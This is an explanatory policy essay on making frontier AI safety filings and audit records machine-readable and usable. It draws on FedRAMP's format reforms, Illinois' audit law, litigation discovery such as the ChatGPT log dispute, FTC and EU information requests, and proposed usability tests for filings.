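| Finding | Assessment results | Not satisfied: the administrators' page allows unlimited tries |
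| Correction | Plan of action and milestones | Add the lock to that page by 1 March; status open |

The documents identify the control by the same code, and the correction refers to the finding by a separate code. Software can therefore trace the overdue correction back to the requirement, or list every service that failed control AC-07.

Frontier AI has no comparable catalogue. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has produced sufficiently detailed and generally accepted audit criteria. Auditors mostly have to use each company's safety framework, so the company would need to number its commitments before an auditor could link findings to them. The later stages would transfer to AI audits more easily, because a test, a finding and a correction are much the same in any audit.

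Users found OSCAL too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools, according to feedback the nonprofit OSCAL Foundation collected for its presentation *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026). They valued the format's flexibility but complained that it created ambiguity, since companies can describe the same thing in different ways.

### FedRAMP's move away from documents

FedRAMP has two routes to certification. The older one, Rev5, developed around long written plans, while the newer one, 20x, relies more on automated checks. FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations in 2025, and none of the submissions used OSCAL, four years after version 1.0 came out. Agencies had no structured files to read, so they had little reason to buy software for them, and cloud companies had little reason to produce them.

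In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed a deadline to break this deadlock. Companies on the Rev5 route would have had to start submitting machine-readable packages after 30 September 2026, and those that still hadn't complied a year later would have lost their certification. Most public comments expressed deep concern about the complexity, and nearly all asked for more time. In March, FedRAMP said in *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) that it would require complete machine-readable packages only for the highest security class and accept semi-structured text for much of the rest.

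It also refused to build software for the companies, because this would take several years and three to five times its budget. It expects industry and groups such as the OSCAL Foundation to provide the tools.

FedRAMP published the final rules in June. According to *What's Changing in 2026*, simplified JSON documents will replace the Word and Excel templates, with OSCAL as an option in some cases. The main document is the Security Decision Record, in which a company explains how it follows each rule, or why it doesn't and what risk this creates for customers. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires both a human-readable and a JSON version.

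| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | Companies can start using the new rules, and new 20x applicants must follow them |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules become mandatory, with later dates for some parts; new Rev5 applicants need a Security Decision Record |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Existing Rev5 companies need a Security Decision Record, with a grace period until their next independent assessment starts |
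| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date |

FedRAMP now has final rules and published schemas, but most of the companies it has already certified don't have to deliver the new records until 2027. It's too early to know whether agencies will find them useful.

The timing rules in FedRAMP (2026) would suit AI audits. An application must describe the service as the company checked it within the previous seven days, and for most classes it must include an independent assessment completed within the previous three months. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor can review only what has changed. Frontier models come out so often that AI auditors could not keep up if they had to start again with each one.

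FedRAMP has abolished the plan of action and milestones, the last document in the AC-07 example, because companies mostly used it to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. It has replaced the plan with a list of accepted weaknesses. An AI audit record should likewise have separate values for "being fixed" and "risk accepted", and name whoever accepted the risk. Otherwise, a company could leave a serious finding "open" for years without admitting that it had decided not to fix it.

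FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report. Instead, the company puts the assessor's results into its own Security Decision Record, an approach that would be risky for AI. Under *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor must summarize failures and disputes, and the company must include that summary. FedRAMP also says the assessor must examine the security measures themselves, not just documents or screenshots. These rules reduce the risk that a company will soften the findings, but a frontier developer has more to lose from a bad audit than most cloud companies do. It would be safer for an AI auditor to file or sign the findings directly. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that the auditor confirm that the company's public summary is fair.

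### Illinois' audit duty and two California bills

Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

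The audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the auditor must identify material deviations from the law and make recommendations. Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can impose security and confidentiality rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring.

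Access to unredacted documents lets the auditor check whether a company had good reason to withhold a test result. But the act largely leaves developers to design their own safety frameworks, so a company could pass the audit by following a weak one. The act also calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of either, so the first auditors will have to choose their own criteria. Unless they record those criteria, nobody will be able to compare one company's audit with another's.

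SB 315 doesn't seem to set a data format for the audit report or its public summary, but it may set one for transparency reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the summaries of risk assessments in those reports must be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify. If so, Illinois goes further than California and New York, whose laws are otherwise very similar. If auditors receive a developer's claims as data, it would make sense for them to return their findings as data too, rather than as a PDF. Illinois has until 2028 to agree a short form with auditors, and the nine parts of the Heron 2 record would be a reasonable start.

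Two California bills, as written in 2025, deal with AI auditing. SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that took part. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Bills can change considerably before a final vote, so anyone planning an audit in California should check the latest texts, including for rules on format. A register could give each auditor a permanent code, which would let readers find every audit by the same firm and see how often it reports a serious problem.

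## How regulatory filings differ from litigation disclosure

Suppose a criminal uses Heron 2, the invented model from earlier examples, to break into a hospital's network. A regulator could look up the model's hacking score in the developer's safety filing. The regulator could also order the developer to hand over the test log and staff emails about the release, which is called compelled production. If the hospital sued, its lawyers could demand much of the same material through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties before a trial. The filing is the only one of these records written for outsiders, since staff wrote the emails for each other and the testing software produced the log.

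| | Regulatory filing | Compelled production | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The law, in the same terms for every developer it covers | The authority, for one investigation | The opposing party; a judge settles disputes about relevance and burden |
| Who writes the document | The developer, for the filing | Mostly staff, earlier and for their own purposes; the developer also answers written questions | Mostly staff, earlier; lawyers select what the request covers |
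| When it is due | At release, after an incident or on a schedule | On the date in the demand | Usually a written response within 30 days, then months of production |
| Form | Mostly the developer's choice under current state laws | The authority's instructions | Whatever the parties agree or the judge orders; otherwise a default rule |
| Who may read it | The public or the regulator, depending on the item | The authority; in the EU, also the accused company, within limits | The other side's lawyers and experts; the public sees some of what reaches the court file |
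| Penalty for defects | Fines for missing or false documents | In the US, a court order and then contempt; in the EU, fines | An order to produce again, costs or, for serious misconduct, losing evidence or the case |

### The default rule on form

In US federal courts, Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies unless the parties agree otherwise or the judge orders something else. It has three parts:

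- A party must produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or organise and label them to match the request.
- If the request doesn't specify a form for electronic information, the party must use the form in which it ordinarily maintains the information or one that is reasonably usable.
- The party doesn't have to produce the same electronic information in more than one form.

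The rule's official notes give some idea of what "reasonably usable" means. *Managing Discovery of Electronic Information* (Hedges, Rothstein and Wiggins, 2017), a guide for federal judges, explains that a form of production generally fails the test if it removes or significantly degrades the other side's ability to search. According to *What is a reasonably useable form of ESI* (Cullen and Dykman), courts are generally reluctant to let a party make a searchable document unsearchable or significantly harder to search.

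But a searchable production doesn't have to be machine-readable, so the hospital might get the Heron 2 log as a text PDF instead of in its native format, the one in which the company created and used it. Hedges and colleagues compare PDFs and TIFFs, a common image format, to photographs of a document. They warn that a financial projection built in a spreadsheet may be useless as a PDF, because the PDF doesn't keep the formulas.

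Native files also keep metadata, such as who edited a document and when. Some courts at first penalised parties for removing it, but judges now tend to consider how much the metadata matters in each case.

Lawyers still argue about whether the labelling duty covers electronic files. Browning (2014), a federal judge in New Mexico, reconsidered his earlier ruling and concluded that the duty doesn't cover them. Kilpatrick Townsend's *E-Discovery Lessons from Sievert Electric Service & Sales Co. v. Storako* (2025) describes a later dispute over the same question, in which one company wanted the other to list the page numbers that answered each request. If Browning is right, a developer can hand over a million searchable emails without indicating which concern the hacking test.

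### Agreements, page numbers and secrets

Parties to larger cases usually negotiate their own format rules, and a judge can turn the agreement into an order. This also happens outside the technology industry. The order in *Wiegand v. One World Foods* (2017), a lawsuit against a barbecue sauce maker, set a format for both paper and electronic documents.

Parties commonly deliver each email as page images, with a text file for searching and a row of metadata. Spreadsheets and databases stay in native form. Every page gets a serial number, called a Bates number, so that lawyers and witnesses can refer to the same page. The metadata row for an email about Heron 2 might look like this.

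| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| first_page | HERON-0004417 |
| last_page | HERON-0004418 |
| custodian | The engineer whose mailbox held the email |
| sent | 2026-05-29, 18:12 |
| subject | "netint rerun" |
| attachment | HERON-0004419, a spreadsheet in native form |
| redacted | No |

This is structured data, but nearly all of it describes the email itself, not its subject. The hospital's lawyers can sort messages by date or sender, but they can't filter them by model version or find every discussion of a particular safeguard. The page numbers also work only within one case, so if a second hospital sued, the same email would probably get a different number. Identifiers in a safety filing would last longer. They would also help in discovery, because the hospital could request every document that mentions HR-0031, the code for the disputed result.

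A party to a lawsuit can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and material prepared for the case. It must describe what it withholds in enough detail for the other side to assess whether the withholding is justified. It usually does this in a privilege log, which lists each document's date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the federal rules don't strictly require a log. Amendments adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), in force since 1 December 2025, require the parties' discovery plan to cover when and how they will describe withheld documents. Hedges and colleagues call logs "problematic at best" for large quantities of electronic files. A judge may privately read the withheld documents, or a sample if there are too many, to check whether the withholding is justified.

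Companies also hand over privileged documents by accident. A "clawback" agreement lets them recover the documents, but only a court order stops outsiders from arguing in other cases that the company has waived privilege. Other sensitive documents go to the opposing side under a protective order, which limits who can read them and what those readers can do with them.

A party that breaks a discovery order may have to pay the other side's costs. The judge can also treat disputed facts as proven, exclude evidence or end the case. If electronic files are lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, the judge can tell the jury to assume the files were unfavourable to that party, but only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them.

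### Following the rules without being much help

In a 2007 employment discrimination case, Blockbuster supplied statistics from its database on a CD, but not in the format the plaintiffs wanted. The court found that Blockbuster had followed Rule 34 and refused to order a new production or impose sanctions. In another case that year, the food ingredients company MGP asked Mars for documents without specifying a format. The court held that Mars could therefore produce them as it kept them.

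Heron's developer could similarly export its test log as a table with every value but no definitions, so a column headed "st" might contain only the numbers 0 to 4. The file would be searchable and in its ordinary form, but readers would need the engineers who built the test to tell them whether 3 meant "refused" or "timed out". The METR researchers had similar trouble at OpenAI when they mistook an agent's name for a project phase.

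The best remedy is to ask for the right form in the first request, where the hospital could specify the native log, the definitions of its fields and a list of project names and model codes. Before agreeing to a full production, its lawyers could ask for a sample and try to reproduce one published score from it. If the developer refuses, the lawyers must try to settle the matter with the developer before going to the judge. Hedges and colleagues suggest that the judge ask what other forms are available, how difficult each would be to produce, what limits the use of the proposed form, and why the producing party removed any useful features. The lawyers can also question an engineer under oath about what the fields mean.

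All of this takes months, and the next plaintiff may have to repeat it. A regulator can write the definitions once and apply them to every developer.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest discovery dispute over AI records is in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The news organisations wanted to see how ChatGPT used their articles and how often it attributed invented material to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs.

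*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organisations then asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

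The court had to decide who should choose the evidence. A search run by OpenAI would have left out conversations in which ChatGPT answered a news question without reproducing an article. Wang considered those relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they could show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers. A search would also have removed most of the conversations needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copied text. If 500 conversations contain copied text, their importance depends on whether they came from 1,000 conversations or 20 million. The same problem would arise if a developer gave a regulator only the test transcripts in which its model misbehaved.

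Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order adequately protected them. He was reviewing Wang's decision rather than making a fresh one, and found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

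OpenAI drew the sample of 20 million logs at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample therefore can't show how companies use OpenAI's models or what more recent models do. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An expert who combined the two sets would have to account for the filter, much as a regulator has to know whether safeguards were on during a test.

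On 9 July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs. They relied on the April testimony of an OpenAI employee, Vinnie Monaco, but the public version redacts what he admitted. Crane-Newman, who writes for the Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that they also accuse the company of destroying millions of chat histories. The Russian technology writer Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, reports their claim that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis.

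OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was protecting users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August it formally opposed the motion, which could prevent it from relying on the 20 million conversations, and denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The judge doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion since. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, was also still undecided on 2 November.

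Whoever is right, the dispute shows that under any disclosure system, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is unable to search its records or unwilling to. The plaintiffs needed two years and an employee's sworn testimony to build their case. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. A regulator could ask developers to describe their log systems and search tools in advance, then have an auditor run a test search.

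### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, data, written answers or testimony without filing a lawsuit. In 2023 it sent one to OpenAI, asking among other things how the company dealt with false statements that its models generated about real people.

The FTC has more control over the form in which it receives documents than a party to a lawsuit does. Under its rules of practice, a company must follow the staff's instructions on how to produce electronic information unless an official permits otherwise in writing. If there are no instructions, the default is the same as in Rule 34. The staff typically ask for spreadsheets and databases in native form, and for emails with their text, metadata and page numbers. The company must list anything it withholds as privileged in a searchable electronic log.

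A company can negotiate an FTC demand for documents with the agency's staff, and it normally has 20 days to ask the Commission to narrow or cancel it. The FTC can't fine a company just for ignoring a demand. It has to ask a court to enforce it, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys the court. The public doesn't normally see the documents, which are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

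The FTC can also order companies to write special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. These reports are closer to regulatory filings, because each company writes new answers to a set of questions. If the FTC used the same definitions and table layouts in every order, it could compare the replies without waiting for Congress to pass H.R. 8094. But it would get the information once, for a particular study, rather than with each new model.

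### Requests from the European Commission

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check whether the provider complies with the law. The request must state its purpose, the information required and the deadline. If the provider refuses, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if its model is safe.

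The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires companies to send documents digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission treats a document as not received if all or part of it is "inoperable or unusable", contains malware or has a signature that can't be verified. The Commission must then tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

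This could become a useful test of format, but the regulation doesn't define "unusable". A corrupted file clearly qualifies. A database with unexplained column names would open normally, so the Commission might have to treat it as received but incomplete. It would be simpler for the Commission to ask for the column definitions in its Article 91 request.

The annex's detailed format rules apply only when a company responds to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The company gets at least 21 days to respond. Its response must allow electronic processing and text recognition, with numbered pages and paragraphs, a common font of at least 12 points and margins of at least 2.5 centimetres. It can have up to 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would slightly exceed this limit. Annexes of evidence don't count towards the limit if they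 are proportionate.

These rules make the legal argument searchable, but they don't make the test results behind it machine-readable. A company could still attach its evaluation logs as evidence. To receive information continuously, the Commission can set up a live data connection with a provider and decide how it works. That could suit reports on safeguards that change every week.

A company facing a fine also gets every document mentioned in the findings against it, with confidential parts removed. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the internal papers and correspondence of the Commission and other public bodies. They can't work for the company, and for three years after the investigation they must report taking a job with it or a competitor. They can use the documents only in that case and related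 proceedings under the Act. This resembles a strict American protective order, except that the Commission sets the terms.

Anyone who supplies a document may have to mark the confidential parts, justify each claim of confidentiality and provide a redacted copy with a short description of what was removed. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A filing system could apply the same rule to blank or withheld fields, since it gives companies a reason to explain their redactions.

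Developers could reasonably object to several parts of the regulation. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights and require the developer to switch off any logging of what it does with them, which might make a leak hard to trace. A rival's outside experts might also read a developer's unredacted documents if these were in the Commission's file. And 21 days is a short time to respond about several models. The regulation addresses some of these objections. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, outside experts working for the Commission must have security protocols, companies can ask for more time, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Turning off the logs is harder to defend, although a developer that could watch the tests might learn what the Commission was looking for. An independent log that neither side could alter, opened only after a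 suspected leak, would address both concerns.

### From court exhibits to a public archive

Most documents exchanged in discovery never become public. Those that do are usually exhibits, which lawyers attach to court filings or show to a jury. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026, including passages from the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The judge ruled that month that a jury should hear the case. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively, and it published longer extracts. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of the journal to the plaintiffs in the copyright case.

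Anyone who wants to follow what OpenAI's managers wrote must look through exhibits from at least two cases. The exhibits have different page numbers and redactions, and no court has a duty to combine them.

Settlement terms can make litigation documents easier to search, as they did in the American tobacco industry. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states. The settlement required them to pay the states and to put millions of documents from the litigation on public websites at their own expense, with specified index fields and search features. In 2002 the University of California, San Francisco, combined the collections in a free online library, which now holds more than 14 million documents. Researchers can search by author, date, company or page number, and by the words in the scanned text.

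The archive includes a 1969 memo in which a tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product". Researchers have used the archive for more than a thousand publications on how the companies studied addiction, advertised to young people and influenced scientists. Many of the documents had been kept in boxes in a warehouse, where few people would have read them in such detail.

However, the public didn't see the 1969 memo until a generation later, too late for many smokers. The tobacco archive also exists only because the states made disclosure part of the settlement, and a private plaintiff may prefer money. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, and most of what the two sides exchanged in that case will probably never be public. If state attorneys general ever settle a major case with an AI developer, they could ask for a searchable archive of its safety records.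 That archive would have to leave out users' conversations and anything that could help an attacker, material that tobacco companies' files rarely contained.

### Does discovery give a truer picture than filings?

A developer chooses what to emphasise in a safety filing, and its lawyers usually edit the text. Discovery can reveal what staff wrote before they knew outsiders would read it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, quotes the head of ChatGPT describing AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. A company facing a copyright claim would be very unlikely to include that description in a report.

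But discovery is also selective. The plaintiffs in a copyright case ask about articles and markets and have little reason to request the results of a biological weapons test. Each side then quotes the messages that help its case, as OpenAI accused Musk of doing. An email can also be wrong. If a Heron engineer wrote "this thing can hack anything" late at night, a jury might remember it better than the score of 18 out of 40, though the score is better evidence.

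Staff also learn to be careful with records that could be disclosed in litigation. Tobacco companies involved their lawyers in scientific research and then claimed that the results were privileged. In 1998 a Minnesota court ordered the release of about 39,000 documents that the companies had tried to withhold. AI developers' staff presumably know that their messages and even diaries may end up in court.

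Discovery is therefore a poor substitute for regular filings, but a good check on them. It shows what people knew and when, while filings can give the same basic facts about every model soon after release, whether or not anyone has been harmed. If Heron's developer filed a score of 18 and its emails showed that staff had already found the copied answers, the hospital could prove more with both documents than with either alone.

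### Do lawsuits make filings vaguer?

A specific statement is easier to use against a company than a vague one. If the developer had reported that Heron 2 could break into office networks, the hospital's lawyers would quote the report to show that the company knew about the danger. A report that said only "The model has some cyber capabilities" would be much less useful to them. State transparency laws don't let individuals sue developers for violations, but a victim could still use a published report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

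Some evidence for this worry comes from finance. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) studied companies that shareholders had sued over their disclosures. The companies gave investors less information afterwards, even though the lawsuits had accused them of misleading investors.

Fear of lawsuits can also make companies more open. Douglas Skinner found in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) that companies often announced bad results early, apparently to reduce the risk of being sued for hiding them. Cao and colleagues' study of how companies write for software found that companies less exposed to lawsuits did more to make their reports sound positive. A developer has similar reasons to disclose a danger, because discovery may later make public emails showing that it knew, which would make its silence look worse.

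All of this research concerns financial reports, and mostly statements that companies could choose whether to make or how to word. Required fields leave less room for vagueness, and a company can defend an accurate number more easily than an optimistic paragraph. Vagueness is a greater risk in judgements, such as whether a model's remaining dangers are acceptable. New York's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith helps companies state such judgements plainly, but it covers only penalties under that law and doesn't stop a plaintiff from quoting the report.

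Lawmakers could also protect the filing itself. American law already bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the facts behind them remain available. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's written risk judgements out of court while leaving its logs, emails and test results open to discovery. Plaintiffs couldn't quote the filing but could still prove what the developer knew. The protection shouldn't cover false statements, or a developer could mislead the regulator and then keep the evidence from the people it harmed.

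## Testing whether a filing is usable

The European Commission can treat an unusable document as never received, but its rules don't define "unusable". An authority could define the word with a series of tests. It makes sense to run the quickest ones first, so that staff don't spend time reading reports that software could have rejected.

| Order | What has to be true | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|
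| 1 | The file opens and a reader can select its text | Software, plus a person who copies a few sentences |
| 2 | The data fit the schema | Software |
| 3 | Every identifier leads to one record | Software |
| 4 | Required fields hold meaningful values | Software flags problems, staff judge them |
| 5 | The prose and the data agree | Software lists mismatches, staff judge them |
| 6 | Readers with disabilities can use the filing | Software, then people who use screen readers and other aids |
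| 7 | Typical readers can answer set questions in a set time | People who don't work for the developer |

A filing could pass all seven tests and still be false. The tests measure whether people can access the information in it, so an auditor still has to compare that information with the logs.

### Opening the file and following its codes

Clicking on a page in Adobe Acrobat Pro can show whether a PDF is a scan. If the whole page is highlighted, it is probably an image, and if a cursor appears, the file contains text, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *Remediating scanned documents*. W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, calls scanned documents "inherently inaccessible" in its guidance *Performing OCR on a scanned PDF document to provide actual text*. The usual remedy is text recognition, which puts a layer of selectable text behind the image.

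A scanned document's text layer can be nonsense even if the page looks normal. A member of a forum run by WebAIM (2020), an accessibility organisation, described a scanned document that had passed two automated checkers although the text layer beneath one paragraph was a string of random letters and symbols. Someone pointed out in reply that the uncorrected text alone invalidated any claim to meet the main accessibility standards. To catch this problem, the PDF Association, an industry group, includes a test step to check that the characters software extracts match what a person sees. Staff can do this by copying a few sentences and a table row into a blank document and comparing them with the page.

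Next, software checks the data against the schema. The authority also needs extra rules that compare fields. JSON Schema, a common language for writing schemas, can require "tasks_solved" to be a whole number but has no standard way to require that it be no larger than "tasks_attempted". Without an extra rule, a record with 41 tasks solved out of 40 will pass.

An identifier resolves if entering it brings up exactly one record. For the invented Heron 2, the code "heron-2-0504" should lead to one model version and "netint-1.2" to one edition of a test. People who aren't allowed to read the log LG-7719 should still be able to enter its code and see that the log exists, who holds it and how to request access. If they got only an error message, they couldn't tell whether the log was restricted or missing.

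The FAIR principles, which Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016 for scientific data, cover much of what makes a filing usable. Data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. "Accessible" here means that people can retrieve the data, with a login if necessary, and doesn't refer to disability. Each dataset should have a permanent identifier, a description in a searchable index, a standard method of retrieval, shared vocabulary, a licence and a record of its origin. The description should stay available even if the data disappear.

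The FAIR principles don't set pass marks, so an authority has to turn each one into a test. They also don't cover accuracy, so a wrong score with a permanent identifier and a clear licence would satisfy them.

### How "not applicable" produces a perfect score

The simplest measure of completeness is the share of required fields that contain something. Suppose the schema has 40 required fields, and Heron's developer fills in 28 and types "not applicable" in the other 12, but a reviewer finds that only three of those 12 don't apply.

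| What counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fields filled before the change | 28 / 40 | 70% |
| Fields filled after the change | 40 / 40 | 100% |
| Informative fields, out of those that apply | 28 / (40 − 3) | 76% |

The developer has gained 30 points without disclosing any information, except perhaps that three fields don't apply. Some hospitals' price files also had cells containing "n/a".

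The schema can prevent much of this by limiting where "not applicable" is allowed. Every test has a number of tries, so "tries_per_task" can never be "not applicable". If another field names an outside evaluator, the evaluator's access can't be "not applicable" either. Where the value is allowed, the developer should have to choose a reason from a list.

The authority would do better still to publish counts instead of a percentage, such as 28 fields answered, three not applicable and nine unexplained. Readers could then see what was missing, and the developer couldn't advertise a score of 100%. Fields that the developer lawfully withholds should have their own count, since the regulator can read them but the public can't.

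### Comparing the prose with the data

If the report's summary gives Heron 2 a score of 18 and the data file gives 15, at least one of them needs correcting or explaining. Software can extract the numbers and ratings from the prose and look for the matching records, but a person has to judge the mismatches, because two different numbers can both be right. For example, OpenAI's two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the biology test, 63% and 90%, differ only in how refusals are counted.

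Embedding the data in the readable report, as the SEC's Inline XBRL does, makes conflicting numbers less likely. But a developer could still write that Heron 2 "solved few of the tasks" next to a tag for 45%. A check of the prose against the data also has to catch tests that the prose describes but the data omit, and bad results that appear only in the data.

Staff may not have time to check everything by hand. Suppose a report contains 300 facts in both forms and 15 of them conflict. If staff check 30 facts at random, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one conflict. That is good enough for deciding whether to do a full check, but staff would find no conflicts in about a fifth of such reports. Facts that determine a release decision, such as risk ratings and safeguard settings, are few enough to check every time.

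### Readers with disabilities

The main standard for websites is WCAG, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. W3C announced in October 2025 that version 2.2 had become an international standard, which may make it easier for countries to adopt (*WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard*, 2025). Its requirements are testable statements at three levels, A, AA and AAA. For instance, a user must be able to operate a page from the keyboard, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 at level AA, and a chart needs a text alternative that serves the same purpose.

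The last of these would help everyone. With a text alternative for OpenAI's ExploitGym chart, sighted readers could look up Astra's success rates too.

A page can pass WCAG and still be unusable for some people. ISO (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines can't address every type, degree and combination of disability. W3C warned in a draft of *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021) that even AAA content would leave some people out, particularly those with cognitive, language or learning disabilities. A 200-page system card full of technical terms is likely to be difficult for these readers.

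A filing rule should name the edition of WCAG it relies on. W3C (2026) is drafting WCAG 3.0 with new approaches to testing, and expects to add, combine and remove requirements before it finishes. If a rule required "the latest WCAG", developers' obligations could change without a decision by the regulator.

The accessibility standard for PDFs, PDF/UA, requires tags that identify headings, the cells in each table row and the order in which to read the page. With proper tags, a screen reader can read a value with its column heading, such as "Solved: 18". Without them, a blind reader may hear "Heron 2, network intrusion, 40, 18" and have to remember which column each number belongs to.

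Software can detect a missing tag but often can't determine whether a tag is correct. The Matterhorn Protocol, a common checklist for PDF/UA, lists 136 failure conditions, and about a third usually need human judgement. For example, a check for missing text alternatives would pass a chart whose text alternative is only "chart". The authority should therefore ask people who use screen readers, magnifiers or keyboard controls to find a few facts in the filing. PDF/UA doesn't cover separate data files, but if the authority displays the data on a website, WCAG applies to the display.

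### Set questions and a stopwatch

Plain-language rules provide criteria for judging a filing's prose. The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly for their intended audience, but it doesn't cover companies' reports. Since 1998, the SEC has required companies that sell securities to write parts of their prospectuses in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. Under ISO 24495-1, an international standard from 2023, the test is whether readers can find what they need, understand it and use it.

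Some authorities may be tempted to use a readability formula because software can calculate it. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Plain-language rules can improve the explanation of a result, but they don't test whether it is true or complete. "The model is safe" has four words and five syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 0.7, suitable for a six-year-old, but it is close to useless as a safety finding.

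Asking people to use the report is more informative. An authority could recruit ten readers, such as policy staff, journalists and researchers, and give them 30 minutes to answer five questions about Heron 2:

- How many of the 40 network-intrusion tasks did it solve?
- Were the safeguards on?
- Has the developer corrected this result?
- Which products use the version that the developer tested?
- Did the model have internet access during the test?

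If the report doesn't contain the answer to the last question, readers should notice that, and those who answer "no" have guessed. The authority should count wrong answers separately from "couldn't find it", because a reader who finds nothing knows to ask the developer, while a reader with a wrong answer may publish it. If a report has separate views for specialists and everyone else, as in Evaluation Cards, each group should test its own view.

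A test with ten readers can expose a bad layout, but it can't prove that a layout works. If all ten answer a question correctly, the failure rate among similar readers could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten readers would all answer correctly about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Language models could take the same test beforehand at little cost. If several models give different answers to a question, the passage is probably ambiguous.

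### Precision and recall

Readers usually begin with a search, and an authority can measure how well it works. Suppose Heron 2's report has 300 pages, with 24 passages on the risk of cyberattacks. A search for "cyberattack" returns 20 passages, 15 of them relevant. These figures are also invented.

precision = relevant passages returned / all passages returned = 15 / 20 = 75%

recall = relevant passages returned / all relevant passages = 15 / 24 = 62.5%

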